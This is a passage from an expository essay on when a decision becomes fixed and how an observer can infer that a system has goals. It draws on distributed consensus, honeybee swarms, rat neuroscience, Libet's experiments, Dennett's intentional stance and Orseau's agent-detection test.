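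The machines keep working while the snapshot is taken, so it may show a configuration that the system was never in. But Chandy and Lamport prove that the system could have passed through that configuration on the way from its state at the start of the snapshot to its state at the end.

This is enough to detect a *stable property*, a condition that stays true once it becomes true, such as a computation having finished. If the snapshot shows the property, the system has it by the time the snapshot ends. Otherwise, the system did not have it when the snapshot began, although it may have acquired it since.

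Univalence is a stable property, because an outcome that has become unreachable stays unreachable. Acceptance of the same proposal by three of the five servers is also stable if each server keeps a record of everything it has accepted. Suppose a snapshot taken from 12:00:00 to 12:00:02 does not show three acceptances, but one taken from 12:00:05 to 12:00:07 does. The servers must then have chosen after 12:00:00 and no later than 12:00:07. More frequent snapshots could narrow this interval. The snapshot method assumes that links lose no messages and deliver them in order. Paxos does not require this, so the bank would need more reliable links for the snapshots than for the choice.

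The investigator also has to know what makes a decision final. Three matching acceptances count as a decision only because the rules of Paxos say so. Nobody has written such rules for a swarm of bees or a brain, so researchers have to discover what makes a decision final in each.

### How a swarm of bees chooses a home

When a European honeybee colony divides in spring, the queen and thousands of other bees leave the nest. Scouts search for a new nest site, and those that find one return to the swarm and recruit others with a waggle dance. Each bee acts on what it has found or on signals from the few bees it meets. According to *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, the colony decides when the number of bees committed to one site reaches a threshold, called a *quorum*.

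A scout committed to one site may also give a *stop signal* to a scout dancing for another, and a dancer that receives several of these signals becomes uncommitted again. *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size*, a study of foraging bees, reports that one stop signal is unlikely to end a dance, but that many together reduce recruitment.

It is not obvious why a swarm would need stop signals, since they undo recruitment that has already succeeded. *A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making* describes a model that helps to explain it. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the proportions of scouts committed to two equally good sites, and let *w* = 1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂ be the proportion that is uncommitted. The proportion committed to the first site then changes at the rate

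d*x*₁/d*t* = γ*w* − α*x*₁ + ρ*wx*₁ − σ*x*₁*x*₂

The four terms stand for uncommitted scouts that discover the site by themselves, committed scouts that abandon it, uncommitted scouts that others recruit, and committed scouts that stop because of signals from supporters of the other site. (Here γ is a rate of discovery and has nothing to do with the γ in the formula for an agent's value.) The equation for the second site is the same with *x*₁ and *x*₂ swapped. Subtracting one from the other gives

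d(*x*₁ − *x*₂)/d*t* = (ρ*w* − α)(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

So if one site gains a small lead by chance, the lead grows when ρ*w* is greater than α and shrinks when ρ*w* is smaller. The term for stop signals cancels because they remove scouts from both sites at the same rate. But stop signals still help the lead grow by increasing *w*, the number of uncommitted scouts, whom the leading site's scouts can then recruit.

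As an invented example, let γ = 0.1, α = 0.3 and ρ = 1. Without stop signals (σ = 0), the swarm settles with about 38% of scouts committed to each site and 24% uncommitted. Any lead shrinks because the uncommitted share, 0.24, is less than α, so the swarm stays deadlocked. With stop signals (σ = 1), a tied swarm has about 28% committed to each site and 43% uncommitted. The uncommitted share is now greater than α, so any lead grows until about 65% of scouts support one site and 5% the other. Only the swarm with stop signals would reach a quorum of half the scouts.

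A quorum of bees resembles the majority of servers in Paxos, but it is less final. Once three of five servers have accepted a value, the other two cannot overturn it. In the model of the bees, scouts can still abandon a site or receive stop signals after their number reaches the quorum, and chance could reverse even a large lead. The decision becomes hard to reverse because the swarm acts on it and moves to the new site.

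A foraging colony benefits from being able to reverse a choice, since a good feeding place can become a poor one within hours. *Social inhibition maintains adaptivity and consensus of honeybees foraging in dynamic environments* compares four ways foraging bees might inhibit each other. In one, bees at the better feeder directly convert bees from the other feeder. In another, two foragers from the same feeder meet and one stops. In the model, the form of inhibition can strongly affect how well a colony adapts when the feeders change.

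### How a rat's brain commits to a choice

*A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making* notes that some researchers see similarities between how neurons interact in a brain circuit and how animals interact in a group. In both cases, many parts with limited information produce one choice. A common model of how the brain does this is an *accumulator*, which adds up evidence until the total reaches a limit.

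Imagine choosing between left and right, with evidence for right increasing the total *z* and evidence for left reducing it. At each moment

*z*(*t* + 1) = *z*(*t*) + *u*(*t*) + η

where *u* is the new evidence and η is random noise. When *z* reaches an upper limit *B*, the choice is right, and when it reaches −*B*, the choice is left. The total then stays where it is, and later evidence has no effect. Reaching a limit is therefore the model's equivalent of becoming univalent.

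Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, looked for the moment of decision in rats. A rat held its nose in a central port for 1.5 seconds while loudspeakers on its left and right played random clicks. The clicks played for 0.2 to 1 second and averaged 40 per second across both sides. The expected split ranged from 39:1 in the easiest trials to 26:14 in the hardest. The rat then received water if it turned to the side that had played more clicks. Because it had to wait before responding, it might make up its mind well before it moved.

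The researchers recorded from 12 rats with probes that each picked up about 320 neurons on average. They first fitted a flexible model to the neural activity and the timing of the clicks, without using data on which side the rats chose. The fitted model showed two phases. At first, the clicks largely determined how the activity changed. Later, the activity developed mostly by itself and in a different direction.

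To find when the change happened in individual trials, Luo and colleagues built a simpler accumulator model in which every neuron can respond to *z* one way before the total reaches the limit and another way after. When many neurons switch together, the model can estimate when the total reached the limit. The researchers counted a commitment once the model gave a probability above 0.8 that the limit had been reached. By this criterion, they detected commitments in 34.7% of trials.

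If these were real commitments, clicks before the estimated moment should have influenced the rat's choice and clicks after it should not. Luo and colleagues tested this on 9,397 trials in which the estimated moment was at least 0.2 seconds from both the start and the end of the clicks. The influence of the clicks fell abruptly to zero after that moment. The timing of the moment varied widely, and it sometimes came more than a second before the rat moved.

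This result strongly suggests that rats often stop taking in evidence before they act, but the test is not fully independent of the estimated commitment times. The model estimated those times from the clicks and the rat's eventual choice, as well as from the neurons. If the last few clicks favoured the left and the rat went right, the model was more likely to estimate that the rat had committed before those clicks, which would make late clicks look less influential. The flexible model does not have this problem, because it found the two phases without information about the choices.

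The method also found no commitment in almost two thirds of trials, although the rats still chose a side. In some of these trials, the recorded neurons may not have provided enough information. In others, the total may never have reached a limit. In that case, the model predicts that the rat turns to whichever side is ahead when time runs out, so it can make a choice without first committing to one.

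### Does the brain decide before the person does?

Brain activity can also begin to change before a decision, and researchers can mistake the early change for the decision itself. The best-known case is the *readiness potential*, a slow change in scalp voltage that can start a second or more before a voluntary movement.

Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, asked how the brain activity that precedes a voluntary movement relates to the conscious wish to move. They studied six students but discarded much of the data from one. Each student watched a spot of light that circled a clock face every 2.56 seconds, and flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it. Afterwards, they reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. To check how accurately the students could time events this way, the experimenters also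 gave them weak pulses on the hand at random moments and asked when they felt each one.

The readiness potential is hard to see in a single trial, so Libet and colleagues averaged 40 trials at a time, aligned to the moment the muscle became active. When the students reported no planning, the potential began an average of 350 milliseconds, and never less than about 150 milliseconds, before the reported wish to move. In sets of trials that included some planning, the average gap was about 800 milliseconds. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act before the person is aware of any decision.

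This conclusion assumes that the readiness potential shows a movement already under way. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that most of the potential reflects random fluctuations in neural activity. In their model, an instruction to move at an unspecified time pushes an accumulator closer to its threshold. Noise then makes the accumulator's level rise and fall, and the person moves when the level crosses the threshold.

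A gradual rise then appears because of how researchers average the trials. They line up every trial by its movement, and the level must have been high just before each movement, so the average rises towards that point. But the level may have risen almost as far many times before without reaching the threshold. Averaging a river's height over the days before each flood would also show a steady rise, even if the river often rose and fell without flooding.

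Schurger and colleagues chose their model's settings to match how long people waited before moving. With the same settings, the model also closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential (*r*² = 0.96). In the model, the decision to move now occurs about 150 milliseconds before the movement, about when the participants reported feeling the urge to move (152 milliseconds before it, on average). On this account, the earlier part of the readiness potential comes before the decision, so there is no long gap between the brain's decision and the person's awareness of it.

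They tested the idea by having participants do Libet's task and, in some trials, interrupting them with a click that signalled them to press a button at once. If the level is always fluctuating, people should respond fastest when it is already near the threshold. As predicted, the voltage in the half second before the click was more negative in trials with fast responses than in trials with slow ones. Participants could not have been preparing for the click, since it came at random.

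Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, let people skip ahead while they waited for a target on a screen, and compared this with skipping on instruction. Brain activity became more similar from trial to trial before self-initiated skips, and more so than before instructed ones, which suggests a consistent process of preparation. An accumulator could reproduce the result, but only if its noise decreased before the action. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, point out that a steady input helps the accumulator reach the threshold, along with the fluctuations. So Schurger and colleagues give a good reason not to date the decision to the start of the readiness potential, but they have not shown that spontaneous movements are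 due purely to chance.

### Fixed, detected and reported

The time of a decision could mean when the outcome becomes fixed, when an observer could detect this, or when the system reports it. In the bank, Anna's withdrawal becomes certain when the third server accepts. An engineer with a probe in every server could detect this immediately, before any machine in the system had the information. Without probes, the engineer could not detect it until the notices from three servers arrived in one place. The system reports it later still, when Anna's terminal pays out the money.

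With the rats, the outcome can become fixed a second before the movement that shows it. The researchers can estimate when it became fixed only after the movement, because their calculation uses the choice the rat made. In Libet's experiment, the report itself involves two times, because the students gave it from memory a few seconds after the movement but dated their wish to shortly before it.

Detecting a decision is different from predicting one. An experimenter who sets the clicks to favour the left by 39 to 1 can predict the rat's choice before the first click, when the rat has not yet decided. Similarly, *Free Will and Neuroscience* observes that the readiness potential would still be predictive on Schurger and colleagues' account, because it comes before both the action and awareness of it. But a sign that a movement is becoming more likely does not show that a person has decided to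 make it.

A report of a decision can also come before the decision, or without any decision having been made. Lamport rules this out for Paxos by requiring that no process learns that the system has chosen a value unless it has. Organisations have no such safeguard. In the majority's view, the tax office's letter to Joseph Pintarich reported a cancellation of interest that nobody had decided on.

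### What noise and changes of mind do to the definition

A configuration is univalent only if the other outcome is impossible. That definition works for machines that follow exact rules, but in a noisy system almost any outcome remains possible. *Nonstationary Stochastic Dynamics Underlie Spontaneous Transitions between Active and Inactive Behavioral States* models an animal's switches between activity and rest as a variable moving in a landscape with two valleys. The variable usually stays in one valley, but noise sometimes carries it over the ridge into the other. By the strict definition, such a system would never commit to either valley, however deep the valley was.

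For noisy systems, we therefore have to choose a high probability as a threshold and say that a system has committed once one outcome is at least that likely. Suppose an accumulator starts at 0, moves up or down by 1 with each toss of a fair coin, and stops at +10 or −10. At +9, it has a 95% probability of reaching +10 before −10. So it commits to the upper outcome at +9 if we set the threshold at 95%, but only at +10 if we set it at 99%.

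The definition also needs a time limit. Given long enough, noise will push the variable out of even a deep valley, so the test must be whether it is likely to stay there for a set period, such as the next minute or day.

This probability is different from the 0.8 that Luo and colleagues used. In the coin-tossing example, 95% is the chance of a particular outcome, given the system's exact position. The 0.8 is an observer's confidence that the total has already reached its limit. An observer with data from only a few neurons might be just 60% sure that a rat had committed, even if the rat's choice was already certain.

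A probability threshold allows for some changes of mind. Of all the accumulators that reach +9, one in 20 will go on to finish at −10. These reversals are consistent with the definition, since that rate is expected with a 95% threshold. But if one in four finished at −10, the observer would have misjudged the odds, and the real commitment point would have to be later.

The same reasoning applies to people who are about to move. Schurger and colleagues compare the decision to move now to tipping the first in a row of dominoes. The rest normally fall, but someone could still remove one near the end, just as a person can hold back at the last moment. If people held back once in 100 times, crossing the threshold would count as a commitment at the 95% level. If they held back three times in ten, it would not, and we would have to look for the commitment closer to the movement.

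An apparent reversal is sometimes a second decision. If the bank later cancels Anna's withdrawal and returns the £80 to the account, the servers have to agree on a new entry in their records. The first entry remains, though its effect on the balance is gone. Whether this counts as one decision that failed to last or as two decisions depends on the outcome in question. The servers committed to entering Anna's withdrawal next, but not to what the balance would be at the end of the day.

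## Does successful prediction show that a system has goals?

We can know when a system settled on an outcome without knowing whether it was trying to bring that outcome about. Dennett judges this by how well the intentional stance predicts the system. He developed this argument over twenty years, and his claims became bolder.

### Dennett's argument

The argument starts from the fact that the strategy works. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett describes a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. Anyone can predict which way it will go without knowing anything about its brain or training. He expected the strategy to work whenever a system is well designed and other ways of predicting it are impractical. If natural selection had shaped creatures on a distant planet, we could work out what they needed, what information would help them get it, and so what they would probably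 do, even if they didn't look or move like anything on Earth.

Dennett at first claimed only that we can predict a chess computer's moves by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Someone who preferred to call them "belief-analogues" would make the same predictions. Ten years later, in *True Believers*, he argued that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". Observers can choose whether to use the strategy, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact.

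Dennett next argues that the strategy is more than a shortcut for people who don't know enough physics. He imagines a contest between a human and a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle. Both watch Mrs Gardner answer the phone. Her side of the conversation makes it clear that the caller will be home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner and should pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will stop on the drive and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating a huge number of interactions, including the braking that avoids a collision five miles away. As with the stockbroker's order, the human relies on a regularity that would hold whichever route or shop the driver chose, and a Martian who used only physics would miss it.

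One could object that the human merely reads this regularity into events. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, responds with a test for whether a pattern is real. He considers a picture made of ten rows of 90 dots. A program prints each row in alternating blocks of ten black and ten white dots, which produces vertical bars, and then adds random errors. One can always describe such a picture by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full listing, whether or not anyone can find that description.

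Suppose that nine of the 900 dots are wrong. Naming one position out of 900 takes about 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so we can describe the picture with a short rule and about 90 bits of exceptions. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, a simple list of the 225 exceptions would be longer than the full listing. But the most efficient code would need only about

900 × (−¼ log₂ ¼ − ¾ log₂ ¾) ≈ 730 bits

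for the exceptions, so the bars are still a real pattern. If half the dots are wrong, the exceptions alone take about 900 bits. The pattern is then no longer there by this test, even though the same program printed the picture.

The test tolerates errors, which matters because no person or machine is perfectly rational. Even if a chess program makes some foolish moves, "it is trying to win" may still be part of the shortest description of its games.

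A pattern can also be real when the underlying physics is completely known. Dennett illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. If exactly two of a cell's eight neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it will be on at the next step, and otherwise it will be off. This rule determines the next state of the grid exactly. In principle, one could build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. To predict its next move from the rule, an observer would have to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. An observer who realised it was playing chess could instead predict the move by looking for the best one.

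Dennett also argues that these patterns have causal power, because we can change them and see what else changes. A restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch" will probably draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its meaning will affect the crowd more than changing its typeface. Knowing what the sign leads people to believe is therefore more useful for predicting how many come in than knowing its physical details.

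### Is there a further fact about what a system wants?

Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who each have a theory of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Both theories predict her behavior well, and each observer allows for some errors. When they disagree, for example about whether she will order steak or lobster, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is. Neither can find anything in the results that would improve their theory. Dennett concludes that both patterns may be real and that no deeper fact determines which theory describes her real beliefs. He accepts this even if they disagree about something as serious as whether she will take her own life.

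An interpretation is suspect if its defenders have to invent a new, stranger excuse each time it fails. Dennett also expects that a system as complex as a person will rarely have two equally good interpretations. He borrows a comparison from the computer scientist John McCarthy, who noted that the longer a coded message is, the less likely it is to have two unrelated solutions.

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if structures in the brain match the pattern in behaviour. Dennett treats this as a separate claim that needs its own evidence, and uses a second set of dot pictures to show why. These pictures have similar bars, but the program that made them started with blurred clusters of dots and sharpened their edges. Since different processes can produce almost the same pattern, we cannot tell from the pattern alone which process produced it.

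Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far Dennett's account commits him to the reality of beliefs, and proposes a stricter test. A system instantiates a pattern well only if a short program can translate the system's physical states into that pattern. With a long enough dictionary, someone could match the ripples on a pond to the moves of a famous chess game, but the pond would fail this test because the program would have to include the dictionary, which would supply all the information about the game.

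### The lectern that wants to stay where it is

If successful prediction is enough to show that a system has goals, then the lectern in Dennett's example seems to have one, because supposing that it wants to stay where it is correctly predicts that it will. Dennett replies that everyone already knew the lectern would stay there, and that attributing a goal to something has to give us better predictions than we could make without it.

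How much attributing goals to a system improves predictions seems to depend on the observer. Someone who knows nothing about heating may find it useful to think that a thermostat wants the room warmer, while an engineer doesn't need to. The test from *Real Patterns* makes this less of a problem because it compares the lengths of descriptions. "It stays where it is" is already about the shortest description anyone could give of a lectern. For a chess computer, a description in terms of winning is much shorter than a list of its physical states, even for an observer who could manage with the list.

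A small improvement in prediction is weak evidence that a system has goals. Dennett mentions an electrician who told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths. This advice was useful for protecting a water pump, but it applies to only one kind of behaviour. Dennett's definition requires a system to be "reliably and voluminously" predictable, so predictions based on its supposed goals must succeed often and in many kinds of situation.

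### The machine that looks up every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that two systems could behave identically in every possible situation while only one of them was intelligent. His example is a machine that has to pass for human in an hour of typed conversation. Its programmers list every possible conversation of that length in which one side sounds like an ordinary person. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with the exchange so far and prints the next line.

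The machine would sound sensible whatever the judge typed, but Block thinks it would have no intelligence at all, because some mechanisms, such as looking up every answer, are not enough for intelligence. He still thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that Martians were intelligent if they behaved like us but had very different psychological mechanisms.

One reply is that nobody could build Block's machine. If the judge had only ten sensible things to say at each of 100 turns, the list would need 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, but the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Dennett observes that making a system even ten per cent more versatile tends to make it many times more complex inside. A real system that copes with a wide range of situations must therefore use something more efficient than a list. Success across many situations is thus good evidence that a system is not just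 looking up answers. This does not refute Block, because his argument only requires the machine to be possible in principle.

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. He compares it to a man who woos someone by reciting romantic poetry that another man whispers to him. The machine likewise only repeats answers that its programmers supplied in advance.

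Block's machine looks different if we ask about goals instead of intelligence. Suppose the programmers stored only conversations in which it tries to sell the judge a car. It would answer each of the judge's objections with a new argument, and we could predict it well by assuming that it wanted a sale. We would be wrong to think that it was working out how to persuade the judge, because the programmers had already done that. But its answers would still be organised to bring about a sale, and the judge would be right to be wary of them. So although the machine shows that we cannot learn what is going on inside a system by predicting it successfully, it does not show that a predictable system lacks a goal in the broad sense.

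### The body with its computer elsewhere

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke gave a related example in *Sense and Content* (1983). He imagined a human body with no brain, controlled by radio from a computer on Mars. Martians have programmed the computer with a vast but finite number of rules for what a typical human would do, given a certain history and current sensory input. We could predict the body's behaviour as well as any person's, yet it seems to have no beliefs or desires of its own.

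The distance between the body and the computer cannot disqualify the system from having goals. In his story *Where Am I?* (1978), Dennett imagines that surgeons have moved his brain to a vat and connected it to his body by radio. He still has beliefs and desires, although the signals now travel further. A defender of the intentional stance can similarly say that the system we are predicting is the body together with the computer. The remaining difficulty, as with Block's machine, is that the computer relies on rules that someone stored in advance.

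Peacocke's example also shows that we can find a goal without finding whose it is. A delivery robot that a person steers by radio may be just as predictable as one that steers itself. If we only watch them make deliveries, the intentional stance will not help us tell which is which. But if we block the radio signal, the first robot will lose its way and the second will carry on.

### Familiar cases and new ones

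Suppose a price-comparison program has recommended the cheapest electricity supplier every day for three years, and that supplier has also happened to pay the program's owner the highest commission throughout. We could predict every recommendation by assuming that the program aims to save customers money, or by assuming that it aims to earn commission. Three years of correct predictions therefore do not show which goal it has. The two assumptions give different predictions only when the cheapest supplier is no longer the one paying the highest commission, which is when customers most need to know which assumption is right.

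Defenders of Dennett can reply that an interpretation has to keep predicting behavior correctly in situations unlike the ones that suggested it. A tester could give the program an invented price list in which the cheapest supplier pays no commission. If the program still recommended that supplier, we could reject the theory that its only goal is to earn commission.

The reply works for situations that someone can create or wait for. For others, we need a reason to expect the pattern to continue. Dennett finds one for people and animals in evolution, which has shaped them to believe and want roughly what they ought to. A new program has no such history, and its users may not know what its developers rewarded during training. Even if we accept that having a goal just means being predictable in the right way, past success does not guarantee that a system will remain predictable in situations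 nobody has observed. To expect that, we would also need to know how the system works or how it was made.

### Why an impression of purpose is weak evidence

The evidence for a goal discussed so far has been predictions that could have failed, but often people have only the impression that something is acting on purpose. This impression is evidence of a purpose only if it is more common when there is one than when there is none. Suppose people had it for 95% of purposeful movements and 80% of purposeless ones, and half of all movements were purposeful. The impression would then raise the probability of a purpose only from 50% to 54%.

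Psychologists have long known how easily people attribute goals to moving shapes. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short animated film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around near a rectangle with a door-like opening. They asked 34 people to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. Nearly all the others described the shapes as people, although two saw birds, and many told a story about a fight or a chase. A second group, of 36 people, was told to interpret the movements as the actions of persons and asked what kind of person each shape was. Most described the large triangle as aggressive. A third group, of 44 people, watched the film backwards, and most still saw human actions, although their stories varied more.

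The experiment does not show that people see purpose in all movement, because Heider and Simmel did not compare their film with one in which the shapes moved at random. They also arranged the movements themselves, so viewers who saw a chase may have correctly detected the film-makers' plan. As with Peacocke's remote-controlled body, the purpose behind the movements came from outside the thing that moved.

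Sometimes nobody has planned a system's movements. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018) describes an experiment in which physicists floated tiny nickel spheres on water and applied an alternating magnetic field. The spheres assembled themselves into snake-like structures that pumped water out at both ends. When a plastic bead attached to one end, it blocked the flow there, and the snake started to swim. It then picked up loose spheres, which made it longer and faster, and a science journalist wrote that it "acts hungry". Yet physicists can explain the snake completely with mechanics, electromagnetism and fluid dynamics.

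Beim Graben concludes that a system may be predictable from the intentional stance without having real beliefs. But the snake is a doubtful counterexample to Dennett because it swims erratically. If we assume that it is hungry, we can explain why it has picked up spheres but may not be able to predict where it will go next.

Computer programs can also give a false impression of purpose. Block describes ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. It looked for key words in what people typed and gave a stock response. If someone wrote "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. But the program rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do, because they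 could then see that its replies depended on key words rather than any interest in their father.

People also tend to assume that someone must be in charge. In *Turtles, Termites, and Traffic Jams* (1994), the American computer scientist Mitchel Resnick called this the "centralized mindset". He gave high-school students a programming language in which thousands of simulated creatures or cars could follow simple rules at once. Two students wrote a program in which each car slowed down if another was close ahead and otherwise sped up. They included a police radar trap, and a traffic jam formed. They expected traffic to flow smoothly when they removed the trap, but jams still formed, and moved backwards while the cars moved forwards.

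Resnick found that people often explained such patterns by assuming a leader, such as a bird at the front of a flock guiding the others. If they could not find a leader, they looked for a "seed" that had started the pattern, such as an accident or a radar trap. Many biologists made a similar assumption for years about slime moulds, whose separate cells gather into a cluster when food is scarce. They thought special "pacemaker" cells directed the others, but mathematical models later showed that identical cells could gather without a leader.

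Resnick's evidence comes mainly from close work with a few students, so it shows how people make this mistake but not how often. The lack of a leader does not rule out a goal. A honeybee swarm has no leader to choose its new home, but its behaviour is organised to find a good one.

### Applying the stance to language models

A language model can hold a long conversation, so it is more tempting to credit it with beliefs and desires than a thermostat or a triangle. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a cautious way to do so. He says a system has a "quasi-belief" if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that belief, and he defines "quasi-desire" in the same way. Suppose a model keeps steering a conversation back to a user's unfinished tax return and adapts when the user changes the subject. We could say it has a quasi-desire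 to get the return finished, without deciding whether it really wants anything.

This is close to Dennett's position in 1971, before he claimed that a predictable enough system has real beliefs. Chalmers leaves open whether such a system has real beliefs, so people who disagree about whether real belief requires consciousness can still agree on what a model quasi-believes.

Chalmers also asks which system has these states. A chess computer is easy to pick out, but a company may run one language model on many machines, in thousands of conversations at once. The same model may recommend caution to one user and play a reckless pirate for another. If we assigned the whole model one set of quasi-desires, we might predict both conversations badly. Chalmers therefore favours assigning them to something closer to the instance that continues through a single conversation, even if different machines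 run parts of it.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), which also draws on Dennett, puts more weight on explanation than on prediction. It asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to see an AI system as an intentional agent that chooses between alternatives and controls what it does. On this approach, talk of goals should help explain why the system did one thing and not another, as well as correctly predict what it does.

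In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers proposes also using evidence from inside the system. He challenges researchers to achieve "thought logging", which means recording an AI system's relevant beliefs, desires and similar states over time. If the price-comparison program had such states, a reliable log might show whether it was pursuing savings or commission before the cheapest supplier changed.

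## How can pursuit of a goal be told from accident?

Without a reliable log of a system's goals, an observer has to work out from its behaviour whether it aimed at an outcome or reached it by accident. A lost dog that turns up at its old home may have been looking for the place, or may have wandered down the right street by chance. Researchers have proposed tests to distinguish the two since the 1940s. The early tests list features that goal pursuit should have, while more recent ones measure how well a goal predicts what a system does.

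### Feedback and the marble in a bowl

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, explained purpose by *negative feedback*. A system with negative feedback responds to the gap between its present state and a target state by acting to reduce it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the idea to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in this way. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* explains that information travels round such a system, and that energy is irrelevant. For example, a thermostat's reading controls the heat in a house, although the boiler supplies all of it.

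Feedback also resolves an old puzzle about how a future outcome could influence the present. A thermostat responds only to the current difference between the room's temperature and the dial's setting, not to the temperature an hour from now.

However, feedback is part of how a system works internally, and an observer may see only the system's behavior. Some systems also pursue goals without feedback. For example, a program could calculate a whole route through a maze and then steer a robot along it with the camera off.

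The philosophers Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel looked for signs of goal pursuit in a system's behaviour. One is *persistence*, meaning the system still reaches the outcome after something disturbs it. Another is *plasticity*, meaning it can reach the same outcome by many routes and from many starting points. A homing pigeon shows both, since it flies home from different towns and corrects its course after a gust of wind, while a leaf that lands on a doorstep shows neither.

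If someone pushes a marble up the side of a round bowl, it rolls back to the bottom, and it gets there by a different path from each point on the rim. Yet hardly anyone would say the marble is trying to reach the bottom, because gravity and the shape of the bowl explain everything it does.

We could try to exclude the marble with a harder disturbance. If the bowl had a groove halfway down, a slow marble would settle in it, but an animal that wanted food at the bottom would climb out. However, this test would also exclude some real pursuers of goals that get stuck, such as a fly that keeps hitting a window pane next to an open door.

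Another option is to require that the part of the system that makes corrections be separate from what it corrects. If we disconnect a house's boiler from its thermostat, the house gets cold while the thermostat still registers the cold. We can't do this to the marble, because its position on the slope directly determines the force that pulls it back. The requirement therefore excludes the marble, but it still includes the simplest thermostat, and to apply it we again have to look inside the system.

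### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau and colleagues compare two probabilities rather than relying on a list of signs: how probable the observed behaviour would be if the system were a device, and how probable it would be if the system were an agent.

Let *x* be everything the system has observed and *y* everything it has done. Each possible device *d* gives those actions a probability, d(*y*|*x*). Nobody knows in advance which device the system might be, so Orseau and colleagues take an average over all of them, in which each device has a weight w_d:

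M_d = Σ w_d × d(*y*|*x*)

They do the same for agents. An agent with the utility function *u* follows a policy π_u, and the average over all the goals they consider is

M_g = Σ w_u × π_u(*y*|*x*)

The weights in each sum add up to 1. If the observer initially thinks that an agent and a device are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

Averaging keeps the comparison fair. The triangle in the grid world has about 10¹⁴ possible tables, and at least one will fit almost any short walk, so a perfect fit proves little. With so many tables, each has only a tiny weight in the average. There are only four balloons, so one that predicts the walk well counts for much more.

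In the grid, M_d predicts the triangle's next move from what it did before in the same situation, meaning with the same kind of cell ahead and the same last move. If the triangle has been in that situation *n* times and made a certain move *k* times, the probability of that move under M_d is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 4). This is 1/4 the first time and, if the triangle keeps making the move, 2/5 the second time and 1/2 the third. The device explanation soon predicts a triangle that always reacts in the same way, but it has to learn each reaction separately.

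The agent explanation needs no learned reactions, because a map of the grid and a goal determine the best moves from every cell. The triangle's error rate ε is unknown, so Orseau and colleagues average over all values from 0 to 1. Suppose the triangle makes 20 moves towards one balloon, and each is the only best move. The average probability of this is 1/21, and the balloon is one of four with equal weights, so M_g is at least 1/84. Random moves would produce the same walk about once in a trillion attempts.

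### Five walks through a grid

Orseau and colleagues made the triangle follow several paths and calculated both probabilities for each one. They reported the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so a lower number means a better prediction. A difference of 1 means that the path is about 2.7 times as probable under one explanation as under the other.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | P(agent) |
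|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | about 1 in 300 million |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | close to 0 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 99.9% |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | over 99.99% |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 8% |

For the triangle that went straight to a balloon, M_d is e^−18.16 and M_g is e^−11.31, so

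P(agent) = e^−11.31 / (e^−18.16 + e^−11.31) = 1 / (1 + e^−6.85) ≈ 0.999

This result depends on starting with equal odds. The walk is about 940 times as probable if the triangle is an agent, so an observer who initially thought that only one such triangle in 1,000 was an agent would end up just under 50% confident that this one was.

The roundabout walk is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one, although the triangle took almost twice as many steps as it needed. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a common measure of navigation that multiplies success by the shortest distance and divides by the distance travelled. The roundabout walk would score 36/66, or about 0.55. That is a reasonable score for efficiency, but the balloon was hard to reach, and a triangle that was not pursuing it would be unlikely to get there. An inefficient pursuit can give more evidence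 of a goal than an efficient one because it is longer and so leaves more behaviour to explain.

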